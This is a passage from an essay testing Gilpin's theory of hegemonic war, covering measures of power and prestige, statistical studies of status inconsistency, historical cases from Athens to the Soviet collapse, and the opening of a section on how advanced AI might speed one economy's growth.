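Beckley defends his measure by showing that it identifies the winners of past wars and disputes more often than CINC or GDP alone. This suggests a way to avoid the circularity, since a researcher can use past wars to choose a measure and then apply it to states that have not fought. But wars are a biased sample. If Hawtrey was right that states settle peacefully when they agree on who is stronger, the record of wars will contain too many contests that looked close beforehand. The sources of strength also change. CINC still counts steel production but has no component that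 directly measures a lead in computing or AI.

### Missions, surveys and speeches

Prestige is harder to measure because it exists in other people's opinions. The usual method is to count the diplomatic missions a state receives. Embassies are expensive, so where a government opens them gives some idea of which states it considers important.

A simple count gives a mission from a minor state the same weight as one from a great power. Jonathan Renshon tried to correct this in *Fighting for Status* (2017), which Levy, Barnhart and colleagues discuss in *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 23* (2019). He used PageRank, the algorithm Google developed to rank websites. In its basic form, each state divides most of its score equally among the states where it has missions, and the calculation repeats until the scores settle. Suppose a prominent state has 0.20 to pass on and missions in four countries, so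 each receives 0.05. An obscure state with 0.02 to pass on and missions in two countries gives each 0.01, so one mission from the prominent state is worth as much as five from states like the obscure one.

The method can give odd results. For 1817 it ranks Bavaria first in the world and England fifth, although at the Congress of Vienna two years earlier England had been one of the leading powers and Bavaria had barely taken part. Robert Trager, one of the reviewers, suspects that the algorithm overrates the small German states because they had dense ties with one another. Counting the missions each country receives hardly distinguishes the United States from China today, because nearly every government has an embassy in both Washington and Beijing. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, instead counts the posts each state has abroad, and its 2024 index gave China 274 and the United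 States 271. These figures reflect how much each government spends on its own diplomacy and are weak evidence of what others think of it.

There is also some doubt about what diplomatic missions measure. *The Determinants of Diplomatic Dyads* (2005) found that trade predicts where states send ambassadors, but military capability does only inconsistently. Governments are also less likely to send ambassadors to a country in civil war. *Recognizing International Status* (2018) argues that status comes from recognition by other states, as when a club admits a member, and cannot be reduced to wealth or arms. China's history supports this. According to Choi in *The Pacific Review*, its diplomatic status did not rise automatically with its economy or army. American recognition in the 1970s prompted other countries to recognize it too.

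These findings make diplomatic missions a measure fairly independent of power, as a test of the theory requires. But missions may be independent of power because they measure something other than prestige in Gilpin's sense, which is a reputation for strength. A government may open an embassy in a country it considers militarily weak.

Pollsters can ask people directly about a country's strength. In 2025 the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries which country was the world's leading economy. In the median country, about four in ten named China and about as many named the United States. Gallup instead asks whether people approve of a country's leadership. In its 2023 surveys the median approval was 46 per cent for Germany, 41 per cent for the United States and 30 per cent for China. These ratings don't measure reputation for power, since Germany would not rank first on that.

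Surveys of the public also leave out the governments that decide whether to give way in a dispute. Barry O'Neill, another reviewer of Renshon's book, adds that status depends on what people think others believe. A diplomat who privately doubts a leading state's strength may still defer to it if everyone else seems convinced. Neither Pew's question nor Gallup's measures what people think others believe.

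Researchers can also read what leaders said, but the same words often fit several motives. On 24 July 1914 the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Sazonov, warned that if Russia failed to protect Serbia it would have to "take second place among the Powers". Renshon reads the warning as mostly about status. Levy and a co-author read it as fear that Russia would lose influence in the Balkans and its reputation for resolve. They note that Sazonov said little about status or honour in his report to the tsar the next day.

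Choosing different measures can reverse the apparent gap. The figures below give China's share of the combined Chinese and US total, as in the earlier example of lagging prestige.

| Measure | China's share of the two countries' total |
|---|---|
| CINC, 2012 | 61% |
| Output at market exchange rates, 2024 | 39% |
| Beckley's measure, adjusted for prices, 2024 | 29% |
| Beckley's measure at market exchange rates, 2024 | 9% |
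| Named as leading economy, 2025 | about 50% |

If China's share of prestige is about half, the world underrates China by about 11 points according to CINC, but overrates it by at least 20 according to Beckley's measure. In the first case, Gilpin's theory implies that China would demand more than others are ready to concede. In the second, the United States is underrated, and the order is not overdue for a correction in China's favour. The comparison is crude because Pew asked only about economies, but better data on prestige alone would not settle which country is underrated.

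### What the statistical studies found

In a footnote, Gilpin connects the gap between power and prestige to "status inconsistency", an idea he traces to Max Weber, and cites Michael Wallace's *War and Rank Among Nations* (1973). In sociology, a person has inconsistent status if they rank high on one scale and low on another, as a rich merchant might in an aristocratic society. Wallace and others applied the idea to states by comparing their capabilities with the diplomatic recognition they received.

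Wallace added up the mismatches across the whole system and compared the total with the amount of war that followed, using data from the 1820s to the 1960s. He found that larger totals went with more war, most clearly after a delay of roughly ten to fifteen years. Such a delay is plausible, since a state may need time to build alliances and arms before it acts on a grievance. But testing several delays gives the researcher more chances to find a false pattern. If a researcher tests four delays, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false result, the chance of at least one false result can be as high as 19 per cent.

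Volgy and Mayhall (1995), in *Status inconsistency and international war*, also looked at the system as a whole. They argued that the effect of status inconsistency depends on conditions in the system, and divided the years from 1950 to 1987 into two periods because those conditions changed. More inconsistency went with more frequent wars in the earlier period, as Wallace had found, but with fewer in the later one. They may be right, but a forecaster would then need to know before a war which conditions hold. Their study also counts wars across the system, and neither period contains a hegemonic war.

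A total for the whole system can also hide the gap that matters most to Gilpin. Yu finds in *Remeasuring Status* that status inconsistency generally decreased between 1960 and 2015, though with large differences between states. If dozens of new countries gradually gained recognition in line with their resources, the average gap would fall even while one challenger's gap widened. Gilpin's theory is about a handful of great powers, so a test of it should give them most of the weight.

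More recent studies test whether individual states are more likely to fight when they have less status than their power would suggest. Renshon (2016), in *Status Deficits and War*, found that states with such deficits are more likely to start wars and militarized disputes, which include threats and displays of force. Deficits within a state's own group of peers matter more than its position in the world as a whole. He also found that states that start conflicts gain status over the next five and ten years. Gilpin attributed such gains mainly to victory, but in Renshon's results starting a conflict brings almost as much status as starting and winning one.

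Renshon's book measures the deficit by how far a state's status rank falls behind its power rank. Suppose a state ranks sixth on both scales, then rises to second in power without gaining any diplomatic missions. Its deficit grows from zero to four places. If it then starts a war, the cause could be the missing recognition or simply the new power. Trager objects that the book's statistical results do not separate the two. Organski's theory predicts war from the rise in power, provided the state is dissatisfied, so the same finding could support his theory.

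The results also vary in ways that matter for hegemonic war. Renshon's tables show no effect of status deficits before the First World War, although historians generally think that governments cared more about status then. Most of the wars on Gilpin's list began in or before that period. The effect is also stronger for small states than for major powers. Kathleen Powers, another reviewer, notes that one might expect this from Renshon's experiments. A threat to their status led people to keep raising their stakes in a game where doing so never paid, but those who felt powerful were less affected. If governments behave the same way, status deficits may explain quarrels between minor states better than they explain the rare wars over who leads the system.

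Choi, in the Journal of Peace Research, studies declining recognition rather than a mismatch between recognition and power. Her measure tracks a state's ties to several overlapping groups in the diplomatic network, whereas Renshon's algorithm placed each state in only one. Over nearly 200 years of disputes, states with weakening ties were significantly more likely to start a conflict. This resembles the fear of decline in Gilpin's account, except that Choi's states are losing recognition, while Gilpin's declining leader typically loses power first and keeps its reputation for a while.

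| Study | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace | Mismatch in the whole system with later war | More mismatch, more war after a delay |
| Volgy and Mayhall | Mismatch in the whole system with the number of wars | More war in the earlier period, less in the later one |
| Renshon | One state's deficit with its own decision to fight | More conflict overall, but no effect before 1914 and a weaker one for major powers |
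| Choi | One state's weakening ties with its own decision to fight | More conflict |

The studies by Wallace and by Volgy and Mayhall come closest to testing Gilpin's claim because they examine the condition of the whole system, but their claim is broader because they count many wars that had nothing to do with leadership. Renshon and Choi test whether a dissatisfied state starts conflicts. It could do so even if hegemonic wars had some other cause. Gilpin could also be right if it didn't, since he allows for the satisfied leader to strike first.

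### Reading the rules in IMF quotas

Rules are easier to measure when they allocate numerical shares. Each member of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) has a quota, which determines how much money it contributes and most of its voting power. The United States has about 17.4 per cent of total quotas and China about 6.4 per cent. At market exchange rates, the United States produces about 26 per cent of world output and China about 17 per cent. Adjusted for price differences between countries, their shares are about 15 and 19 per cent. Either way, China's quota share is well below its share of output. Japan's quota is slightly larger than China's, though its economy is about a fifth the size.

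The IMF's quota shares also show the delay. In December 2010 its members agreed to raise China's quota share from 4.0 to 6.4 per cent, when China produced about 9 per cent of world output. The change took effect only in January 2016, after the US Congress had approved it, and by then China produced about 15 per cent. The gap grew from about 5 percentage points when members agreed to the reform to about 8 when it took effect, and it is now more than 10.

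Members have not agreed on another shift, so in 2026 China still has the share that the 2010 reform gave it. In December 2023 they approved a 50 per cent increase in quotas, but in proportion to existing shares, so it does not raise China's share. They had hoped to have proposals for realigning the shares by June 2025. That October, the Fund's ministerial committee instead aimed to settle general principles by the spring of 2026 and leave the shares for later negotiations.

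Changes to IMF quotas need 85 per cent of the votes, and the United States has about 16.5 per cent, enough to block any change on its own. The IMF's own formula, which combines output with trade openness and other factors, would give China roughly 14 per cent of quotas. If every other member gave up the same proportion of its quota to make room, the American quota share would fall to about 16 per cent and its vote share to a little over 15 per cent, just enough to keep its veto. This case fits Gilpin's claim that the rules protect the states that wrote them.

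The case also shows how a gap in the rules differs from a gap in prestige. Finance ministers know how large China's economy is, but China's quota lags because changing it requires consent from governments that would lose by the change. China's position also varies between institutions. It has a permanent seat and a veto on the UN Security Council, the same formal rights as the United States. The gap in the Fund has widened for more than fifteen years without bringing the two countries to war, while China has put money into new banks. This fits Gilpin's general idea of disequilibrium, but a mismatch in one institution is not enough to predict a hegemonic war.

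### What a fair test would need

A researcher would have to choose the measure of power in advance and keep it even if the results were disappointing. The measure of prestige should come from a separate source. Each year, researchers could ask officials in third countries which of two powers they think would win a war, and which they think other governments expect to win. The answers would be closer to what Gilpin meant by prestige than the number of embassies or approval ratings. For past wars, historians could use estimates that general staffs and ambassadors wrote before the fighting.

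The test also needs to measure the distance between states, because ranks alone can mislead. O'Neill and Renshon agree that during the Cold War the two superpowers were much closer in status than the second and third states were. A rise from third to second would have been enormous, but it would have counted as only one step in a ranking.

A researcher then needs to set a threshold for the gap that is predicted to lead to war, such as 10 percentage points for five years. Gilpin gives no figure, and Powell's bargaining model suggests there may be no natural threshold, because the risk of war in the model rises gradually as the gap between power and benefits grows. The researcher could instead predict that larger gaps make war more likely. Evidence could contradict either prediction, but not the claim that a sufficiently large gap leads to war, because nobody has said how large is sufficient.

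The length of the prediction window matters just as much. Gilpin's 1981 list has five modern hegemonic wars, or about one every 70 years in the three and a half centuries before 1945. If such wars had broken out at random at that rate, a prediction of one within ten years would come true about 13 per cent of the time, and a prediction of one within fifty years about half the time. A single correct prediction with a fifty-year window is therefore weak evidence for a theory.

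Testing the theory also requires agreement on which wars it should predict. *War and Systemic Capability Reconcentration* (1988) compares five definitions of the wars that changed the structure of the system, and reports that analysts do not fully agree on which wars qualify or how to identify them. A researcher who can choose among definitions after seeing the results has another way to make the theory fit.

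Five wars are too few for a convincing statistical test, and since 1945 nuclear weapons could have prevented a war that the theory would otherwise expect. It may be better to test the changes Gilpin says should come before a war. As the hierarchy of prestige weakens, the dominant state should find it harder to get its way, the challenger should demand larger changes, and alliances should harden into opposing camps. Researchers can count failed demands and track alliance commitments year by year. If the gap between the leading powers widened for twenty years and none of these changes followed, that would be strong evidence against the theory.

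## How well the great wars of the past fit the theory

A past war supports Gilpin's theory only if it meets three conditions. Before the fighting began, the distribution of power must no longer have matched the established ranking and rules. This mismatch must have helped to cause the war, and the peace must have made prestige and rules match power again. A war can easily meet one condition and fail another.

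### Athens and Sparta

In *History of the Peloponnesian War*, Thucydides separates the complaints each side made in public from what he thought was the truest explanation for the war. In Charles Smith's 1919 translation, that explanation is "the growth of the Athenians to greatness, which brought fear to the Lacedaemonians" (the Spartans).

Gilpin's 1988 article follows Thucydides in explaining Athens's growth. The soil around Athens was too poor to tempt invaders, so refugees from wars elsewhere in Greece settled there. The city outgrew its farmland and turned to trade and sea power, and its new walls cancelled much of the advantage of Sparta's infantry. Sparta could not easily copy Athens because its farming depended on the helots, an enslaved population that might revolt. Gilpin thinks this is why the Megarian decree caused such alarm. If Athens regained control of Megara, it would have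 a way into the Peloponnese and could help the helots revolt.

The historian Donald Kagan concluded that Athenian power "did not grow between 445 and 435", as quoted in The Strategy Bridge's *Revisiting Thucydides’ Explanation of the Peloponnesian War* (2016). If it grew at all before the war, he thought, it did so after a civil war in the small city of Epidamnus drew in Corinth, Sparta's main ally, and Corcyra, a neutral city with a large fleet. Corcyra asked Athens for help, and Athens made it an ally. In that case, Athens gained power through the quarrel that led to war, not before it. Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank, notes that the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow also rejected the usual account in 1991 because Athens was not growing stronger.

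Gilpin replied that the Spartans believed Athens was growing. A defender could add that the size of the mismatch between power and prestige matters more than what happened in a single decade. Athens had become far stronger since the Greeks drove out the Persians in 479, and its prestige might have taken fifty years to catch up. But the truce of 445 had already adjusted the rules. Athens gave up several places in and around the Peloponnese, and each side in effect accepted the other's alliance. If the truce roughly matched the balance of power, and that balance then held for ten years, there was little mismatch left for a war to correct.

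Lebow and the classicist Daniel Tompkins, in Washington Monthly (2016), also object to casting Sparta as the dominant state and Athens as the newcomer. Athens had been extending its influence for half a century, and Persia, the strongest state in the region, stayed out of the war until near the end. They doubt the usual translation, "made war inevitable", because the Greek verb suggests that Sparta felt pressed to fight but could have chosen otherwise. They think Sparta feared more for its leadership and self-respect than for its safety. Their view is closer to Gilpin's than they imply, since he also thought that states fight over rank, though he thought rank mattered mainly because it brings compliance.

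Lebow and Valentino (2009), in *Lost in transition*, make a broader case against the idea of a dominant state. They find that no state has been able, for any extended period, to order the international system to suit itself at the other major powers' expense. They also find that changes in the ranking of the leading states are rare, seldom result from differences in economic growth and usually happen peacefully. When such changes coincide with wars, the war is more often the cause of the change than its result.

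They criticize Organski's power transition theory. The first criticism applies only partly to Gilpin's looser idea of control, because he never claimed that any state had controlled a system completely. The finding about causes is a more serious problem for him, since his cycle requires the shift in power to come first.

The outcome of the Peloponnesian War is the hardest part to fit. Sparta won in 404 BC with a fleet that Persian money had helped to build. In 386 Persia took back the Greek cities of Asia Minor with Sparta's consent. Thebes broke Sparta's army in 371, and in 338 Philip II of Macedon defeated Athens and Thebes and took control of Greece. Gilpin holds that the war came from a change that favoured trade and navies over farming and infantry, yet Sparta won despite being disadvantaged by that change. He attributes this to Athens abandoning Pericles' cautious strategy. But if Athens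 was the stronger state, the war gave leadership to the weaker one, and if Sparta's victory shows that Sparta was stronger, the ranking before the war was already correct.

### Habsburgs and Bonapartes

In Gilpin's view, the Thirty Years' War decided whether the Habsburg dynasty or independent states would organise Europe. The war greatly changed both rules and prestige. It established sovereignty and non-intervention as governing rules, and according to Levy's *Theories of General War* (1985), it ended Spain's century as the leading European power and put France in its place.

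It is less clear that a rising state's frustration caused these wars. Lebow and Tompkins argue that the largest modern wars usually came from a state that was already very strong and wanted to dominate the continent, as under Philip II of Spain, Louis XIV and Napoleon, and as Germany did in both world wars. These states already benefited from existing arrangements at least as much as any other, and in this view they risked wars of conquest largely for glory or status. Gilpin's third assumption, that a state keeps expanding until further expansion brings no net benefit, could cover some of these cases. But then an ambitious leader causes the war, whether or not there is a gap between power and prestige.

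The timing of the Napoleonic wars is a problem for the theory. Gilpin thinks the most important change in power was organisational, because mass conscription let France field armies that its enemies could not match. But France ordered mass conscription in August 1793, more than a year after it went to war with Austria in April 1792, so the war began before this sudden growth in French power. Gilpin can point to earlier changes, such as Britain's mastery of naval warfare and the nearly century-long contest between Britain and France, but these make a weaker case for a new disequilibrium in 1792.

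The settlement of 1815 fits much better. The victors contained France but let it remain a great power. They left it with roughly its 1790 borders and in 1818 admitted it to their regular consultations. Every major power had a place in the resulting order, and no general war broke out for 99 years.

### Germany before 1914

Before the First World War there is no doubt that power had shifted. The economic historian Paul Bairoch estimated how much of the world's manufacturing each country did:

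| | 1880 | 1900 | 1913 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 22.9% | 18.5% | 13.6% |
| United States | 14.7% | 23.6% | 32.0% |
| Germany | 8.5% | 13.2% | 14.8% |
| Russia | 7.6% | 8.8% | 8.2% |
| France | 7.8% | 6.8% | 6.1% |

Germany's lead was larger in heavy industry. In 1913 it made 17.6 million tons of steel to Britain's 7.7 million, according to figures in Paul Kennedy's *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987). Germany's total warship tonnage rose from about an eighth of Britain's in 1880 to nearly half in 1914.

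Germany's reputation had not lagged far behind its power. Since its defeat of France in 1871, other governments had regarded its army as one of the best in the world, if not the best. Germany's grievance was mainly about territory and influence overseas. It began to acquire colonies only in 1884, and in 1914 its empire was still much smaller than Britain's or France's. When Bernhard von Bülow, the foreign secretary, asked for a "place in the sun" in 1897, he was talking about China and the colonies. So the war of 1914 fits Gilpin's general idea of disequilibrium better than the idea of a gap between power and prestige.

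By then Britain had settled its main disputes with the United States, Japan, France and Russia. British politicians had also considered finding more resources for the country's existing commitments, either by binding the empire more closely together or by reviving the economy. Gilpin says the imperial plan had too little support at home and abroad, and he agrees with the economist W. Arthur Lewis that social, political and ideological obstacles blocked the economic one. That left retrenchment, which failed only with Germany. In Gilpin's account, it failed there because the naval race affected the basic security of both countries, and neither would compromise for fear of putting itself in the other's hands, which bargaining theorists would call a commitment problem.

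This explains why Britain and Germany distrusted each other, but not why war came in 1914. Britain had largely won the naval race by 1912, when Germany began to prioritize its army. The crisis began in the Balkans, where Austria-Hungary and Russia were competing for influence. German generals were more worried about Russia than about the Royal Navy. Germany's foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, later recalled the chief of the general staff telling him in the spring of 1914 that Russia would finish rearming in two or three years and that Germany should fight before then.

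That preventive motive fits the theory, but it belonged to Germany, which is supposed to be the challenger. Germany was rising relative to Britain but expected to decline relative to Russia. Levy avoids the puzzle by treating continental Europe as the system that mattered, since Germany was already the strongest power there and Russia was the rising one. The war still came from a feared shift in power, but the shift was between Germany and Russia, while accounts of hegemonic war usually describe one between Germany and Britain.

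The slowing of Germany's own growth may also have caused anxiety. Its share of world manufacturing rose by nearly five percentage points between 1880 and 1900, but by less than two in the next thirteen years. Goldstein, in *The War/Hegemony Debate 2*, reviews a study by Charles Doran and Wes Parsons that fits this pattern. They drew smoothed curves of the relative power of nine great powers between 1815 and 1975 and compared them with 77 cases in which such powers started wars. The wars were more likely to become extensive if they began near a turning point in the curve of the power that started them, especially where its growth or decline changed pace. Goldstein is somewhat sceptical because he finds parts of the method ad hoc.

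Lebow and Tompkins explain the First World War by miscalculation. Austria-Hungary and Germany expected Russia to stay out when Austria attacked Serbia. If Russia fought, they expected France to stay neutral, and they did not expect Britain to join even if France did. Gilpin would agree with much of this, since he held that governments seldom intend a hegemonic war. But if the decisive mistake was misjudging what other governments would do, the shift in power better explains why so many states had reasons to join the war than why it began.

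### The peace of 1919 and the peace of 1945

Gilpin says the settlement of 1919 did not reflect the real balance of power. The clearest evidence is the states it left out. The US Senate twice refused to approve the Treaty of Versailles, so the United States never joined the League of Nations, which was supposed to keep the peace. The victors excluded Germany from the negotiations, kept it out of the League until 1926, and limited its army to 100,000 men. They did not invite Soviet Russia to the negotiations, and it joined the League only in 1934.

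In 1913 these three countries did about 55 per cent of the world's manufacturing, while Britain, France, Italy and Japan, which took the first permanent seats on the League's Council, did about 25 per cent. The war had tested every state's strength, as Gilpin's theory requires, but the strongest state then withdrew, and the treaty kept another well below its potential. Goldstein summarises the political scientist George Modelski's account, in which the United States neither took the leading position open to it nor proposed another scheme for world order. The economist Charles Kindleberger blamed the severity of the 1930s depression mainly on this lack of leadership, since Britain was unable to lead and the United States was unwilling.

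The mismatch made it easier for Germany to revise the treaty, because the two countries responsible for enforcing it could not count on American or Soviet help. It explains the war of 1939 less well. Between 1935 and 1938 Germany brought back conscription, sent troops into the Rhineland, annexed Austria and took the Sudetenland from Czechoslovakia. By the end of 1938 it had escaped most of the treaty's military limits and recovered a position much closer to its strength, without a war. If the gap between its power and the rules had been the main cause, the danger of war should have fallen by then. Hitler wanted an empire in the east that no correction of Versailles would have given him, so the gap explains his opportunity to expand better than it explains his aims.

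The settlement of 1945 matched power better. The winners occupied Germany and Japan, so the losers could not quickly rebuild their armies and try again. The new order also included the two strongest states. The United Nations gave permanent Security Council seats and vetoes to the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China, and the first two alone did about 55 per cent of the world's manufacturing in 1953, the first post-war year in Bairoch's estimates. At Bretton Woods in 1944, the United States and its allies had agreed to fix other currencies against the dollar, which fairly reflected American economic weight.

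This time the United States accepted leadership. Modelski dates the decision to 1947, when the country promised to help Greece and Turkey resist communist pressure and offered Marshall Plan aid to rebuild Europe. The decision came two years after the fighting ended, so victory alone did not bring it about. The United States had declined to lead in 1919, even though it was also the strongest country on the winning side then.

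The match was not perfect. Britain and France kept a formal rank that their economies no longer supported, and China's seat belonged until 1971 to a government that had lost the mainland in 1949. The former Allies did not sign a final settlement with Germany until 1990. Still, the arrangement accommodated later growth well. Lebow and Tompkins point out that West Germany and Japan became economically strong again and defended the economic order rather than trying to remake it. They attribute this to the Western powers having negotiated the order and all gained from it. Gilpin would stress American power, but the two explanations are compatible, since the United States was strong enough to set the terms and chose terms that others could accept.

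### Britain makes way for the United States

Growth alone does not explain why Britain saw Germany as a more dangerous challenger than the United States. In 1913 the American share of world manufacturing was more than twice Germany's, and Britain and the United States had fought two wars since 1775.

In 1895 President Cleveland's government demanded that Britain submit its border dispute with Venezuela to arbitration, and the secretary of state, Richard Olney, told London that the United States was "practically sovereign on this continent". Britain agreed, and in 1899 the tribunal awarded most of the disputed land to British Guiana. Britain had mainly conceded prestige, by giving up its claim that Washington had no right to interfere. In 1901 it gave the United States a free hand to build and control a canal across Central America. In the Washington naval treaty of 1922, it accepted equality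 with the American fleet in battleships, ending its long insistence on having the strongest navy in the world.

Defenders of the theory can answer that Britain had conceded primacy in one region but not yet the leadership of the system. The timing supports them if naval power is the measure. The political scientist William Thompson, whose figures Goldstein reports, counted the major warships of the leading sea powers since the 1490s. By his count, the United States passed Britain only in 1941, about half a century after passing it in manufacturing. The final change of leadership would then have come during a hegemonic war, although Britain and the United States were on the same side.

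Another answer is that American strength did not threaten Britain the way German strength did. The Finnish scholar Raimo Väyrynen, whom Levy discusses, saw the absence of an Anglo-American war as an anomaly for power transition theory. His explanation was that Germany was closer and that American forces were modest in size at the turn of the century. Levy doesn't find the absence surprising, because great powers have generally feared nearby armies more than overseas wealth. In the late seventeenth century the other powers united against the French army, though the Dutch were the great maritime power, and in the 1790s they feared revolutionary France more than Britain.

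Organski's followers would add that the United States was broadly satisfied with the existing order. They may be right, but it had refused to accept Britain's position in the Caribbean and later refused to accept Britain's lead at sea. Calling the United States satisfied because it did not fight is circular. Distance and the type of military force better explain why it did not fight, because an observer in 1895 could have seen both. They also narrow the theory, because a large shift in power would then lead to hegemonic war only if the challenger's forces can reach the dominant state or something that state is prepared to fight for.

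### The Soviet collapse

The end of the Cold War is a harder case for Gilpin's theory because one of the world's two strongest states disappeared without a general war. In 1989 the Soviet Union let communist governments fall across Eastern Europe, although it had sent troops to preserve communist rule in Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968. It still had more than 300,000 soldiers in East Germany, yet in 1990 it agreed to a united Germany inside NATO. The Soviet Union broke up at the end of 1991.

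*The Continuation of History* (Lemke 1997) applies power transition theory to the end of the Cold War and concludes that it greatly reduced the prospect of a major war. In this theory, first proposed by Organski, the danger comes when a dissatisfied challenger catches up with the dominant state. By Angus Maddison's estimates, Soviet output in 1989 was little more than a third of America's, so the Soviet collapse widened an already large lead, and the theory predicts peace. The CINC index of capabilities, however, put the Soviet Union ahead. If the index was right, the challenger had caught up without the war that the theory predicts.

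Gilpin's claims about decline are harder to defend. He thought that states facing a choice between decline and war had usually fought, and that they seldom retreated voluntarily. But the Soviet Union gave up its whole sphere in about two years. His defenders can reply that he was describing tendencies, and that fighting NATO would have solved none of the country's economic problems and could have led to nuclear war. They can also say that the leadership of the wider system did not change, because the United States already held it. But within the Soviet sphere, the state that had governed the region and set its rules stopped doing so, which is what Gilpin meant by systemic change.

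The peace also left some of the rules out of line with power. Russia inherited the Soviet veto in the United Nations, but its economy shrank by about 40 per cent during the 1990s, so its formal rank was much higher than its output would suggest. No general conference like the one at Vienna settled Russia's place in Europe, and several of its former allies joined NATO in 1999. Someone who believes that only a great war can produce a clear settlement might point to the later disputes over NATO's expansion and to Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but great wars can also end in bad settlements, as the First World War did at Versailles.

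### Which wars count

These judgements concern a few famous wars, but a theory about all hegemonic wars needs an agreed list, and scholars do not have one. The political scientist Joseph Nye counts ten general wars since the modern state system developed, but says historians disagree about which were hegemonic. Levy compared the rival lists in 1985 and made his own. The table shows his list and Gilpin's 1981 list beside those of Modelski and the sociologist Immanuel Wallerstein, as Goldstein gives them.

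| Wars | Gilpin | Modelski | Wallerstein | Levy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian wars from 1494 | No | Yes | No | No |
| Dutch revolt and Spanish Armada, to 1609 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Thirty Years' War, 1618–48 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Wars of Louis XIV, to 1713 | One long struggle | Only from 1688 | No | Three wars |
| Austrian Succession and Seven Years' War | No | No | No | Two wars |
| French Revolution and Napoleon | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
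| World wars | Two wars | One war | One war | Two wars |
| Total | 5 | 5 | 3 | 10 |

Gilpin and Modelski each list five great wars, but they disagree about what happened before 1688. Gilpin's first modern case, the Thirty Years' War, falls in a period when Modelski thinks the system had a settled leader. Much of the disagreement arises because the scholars study different kinds of power. Modelski studies control of the oceans and of trade between continents, and he sees Portugal, the Netherlands, Britain and the United States as having led the world in turn, with Britain leading twice. Levy studies the balance among armies in Europe.

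As Goldstein notes, Levy and Modelski also use similar terms for opposite sides. Levy's leading power is the state that threatens to dominate the continent, such as Napoleon's France, while Modelski's world leader is the sea power that organises the coalition against it. A researcher who asks whether the leading state or the challenger started the Napoleonic wars can therefore get opposite answers, depending on whose definition they use.

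Levy's list follows the most explicit rules. For a war to count, at least about half of the great powers must take part, and the fighting must kill at least 1,000 soldiers for every million people in Europe. It must also be a war in which one side's victory could produce a new leading power or overthrow the old one. Because this last rule depends on what the war could have changed rather than what it did change, Levy's definition doesn't guarantee that such wars remake the international order.

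He also objects to counting the two world wars as one, which Gilpin does in his 1988 article. The world wars were twenty years apart, while the end of the internationalised Dutch revolt and the start of the Thirty Years' War were only nine years apart, yet none of the lists that Levy reviewed joins those two. Merging the world wars makes it look as if a single struggle replaced British leadership with American leadership, but the researcher is supposed to be testing whether such wars produce a new leader. The merger also treats the failure of the 1919 settlement as part of the war, so that failure no longer counts against the theory.

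Modelski claims that the great wars come about once a century. The five he lists began in 1494, 1579, 1688, 1792 and 1914, at intervals of 85, 109, 104 and 122 years. If the next interval fell within the same range, the next great war would begin between 1999 and 2036.

Gilpin liked the idea but complained that nobody had identified a mechanism that could produce such a cycle. Modelski had suggested a "Buddenbrooks syndrome", named after Thomas Mann's novel about the decline of a merchant family, in which one generation builds, the next consolidates and the third loses control. Gilpin found this no more convincing than the sixteenth-century saying that peace brings riches, riches bring pride and anger, and anger brings war, until poverty leads people back to peace. He also refused to rank Portugal and the Netherlands as world powers alongside Britain and the United States.

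Later work by Karen Rasler and William Thompson, according to Goldstein, found that the winners of these wars owed much of their success to cheap credit. Spain, which lost, declared bankruptcy six times between 1557 and 1647, while the Dutch and later the British could keep borrowing. But victory also left the winner with a permanently larger debt, which helped weaken its position. This fits Gilpin's account of the costs of leadership, but it does not explain why leaders should take a hundred years to weaken. Another possible explanation is that a generation exhausted by war avoids the next one until memories fade. Levy and Clifton Morgan looked for this effect among the great powers and found no evidence of it.

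The political scientist Graham Allison counted rivalries instead of hegemonic wars. In *Destined for War* (2017) he identified 16 cases in the past five hundred years in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and found that 12 of them (75 per cent) ended in war. The exceptions were Portugal and Spain in the late fifteenth century, Britain and the United States, the Cold War, and Germany's rise within Europe since 1990. Even if the cases were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anything from about 50 to 90 per cent.

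Critics have focused on how Allison chose his cases, which were not a random sample. He set no numerical threshold for when a rising power becomes a threat to a ruling one. Rivalries that ended in famous wars are easy to find in history books, but a rise that caused little trouble may never have struck anyone as a rivalry. If he missed five peaceful cases, the share that ended in war falls from 75 per cent to 57 per cent.

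Some of the wars are also doubtful examples. Allison includes the war between Japan and the United States that began in 1941. Lebow and Tompkins call this ludicrous because Japan's economy was, by their figure, one-eleventh the size of America's. Maddison's estimates put it closer to a fifth, which still left Japan far from overtaking the United States. Lebow and Tompkins attribute Japan's attack to the American embargoes on oil and scrap metal, and to Japan's false hope that a successful attack on Pearl Harbor would let it act freely in the Pacific.

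To show that rising powers make war more likely, Allison would also need to compare his figure with the rate of war between similar pairs of states whose relative power was steady. Levy counted 64 wars between great powers in the five centuries after 1495, or about one every seven and a half years. Over a rivalry lasting several decades, two great powers might well have fought whether or not one was overtaking the other.

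Lebow examined the 94 wars since 1648 that had at least one great or rising power on each side, and found none that resulted from a power transition. Rising and dominant states hardly ever fought each other, and when they did, they were usually members of coalitions in wars that had begun for other reasons. They more often attacked weaker countries or great powers in decline. But because his data contain only wars, they cannot show how often one state overtook another in peace, or whether war was more common during such transitions. His finding also depends on how he explains each war. Allison treats 1914 as a clear case of a rising Germany colliding with Britain, while Lebow attributes the war to German ambition and a series of bad guesses in Vienna and Berlin.

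## Whether advanced AI could open a gap between power and prestige

In the preface to his 1981 book, Gilpin expects a state to try to change the system when its relative power rises or when change becomes easier. Advanced AI here means AI that can do most of the research, economic and military work that now needs skilled people, which many writers call artificial general intelligence (AGI). It might have either effect. One state's economy could grow far faster than the others, a state could gain strength that its rivals cannot see, or coercion could become easier. Power could also pass from states to the companies that build the AI. None of this has yet happened on a scale that would change world leadership, so the arguments rest on economic models, scenarios and comparisons with older technologies.

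### One economy pulls ahead

In the earlier example of lagging prestige, the challenger grew by 6 per cent a year and took 18 years to draw level with a leader growing by 2 per cent. Suppose AI lets the challenger grow by 25 per cent a year instead. It then draws level after ln 2 ÷ ln(1.25/1.02) years, or about 3.4. As before, opinion closes a tenth of the distance each year.

| Year | Dominant state's power | Challenger's power | Challenger's share of power | Challenger's share of prestige | Gap in points |
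|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0 |
| 3.4 | 1.07 | 1.07 | 50.0% | 35.2% | 14.8 |
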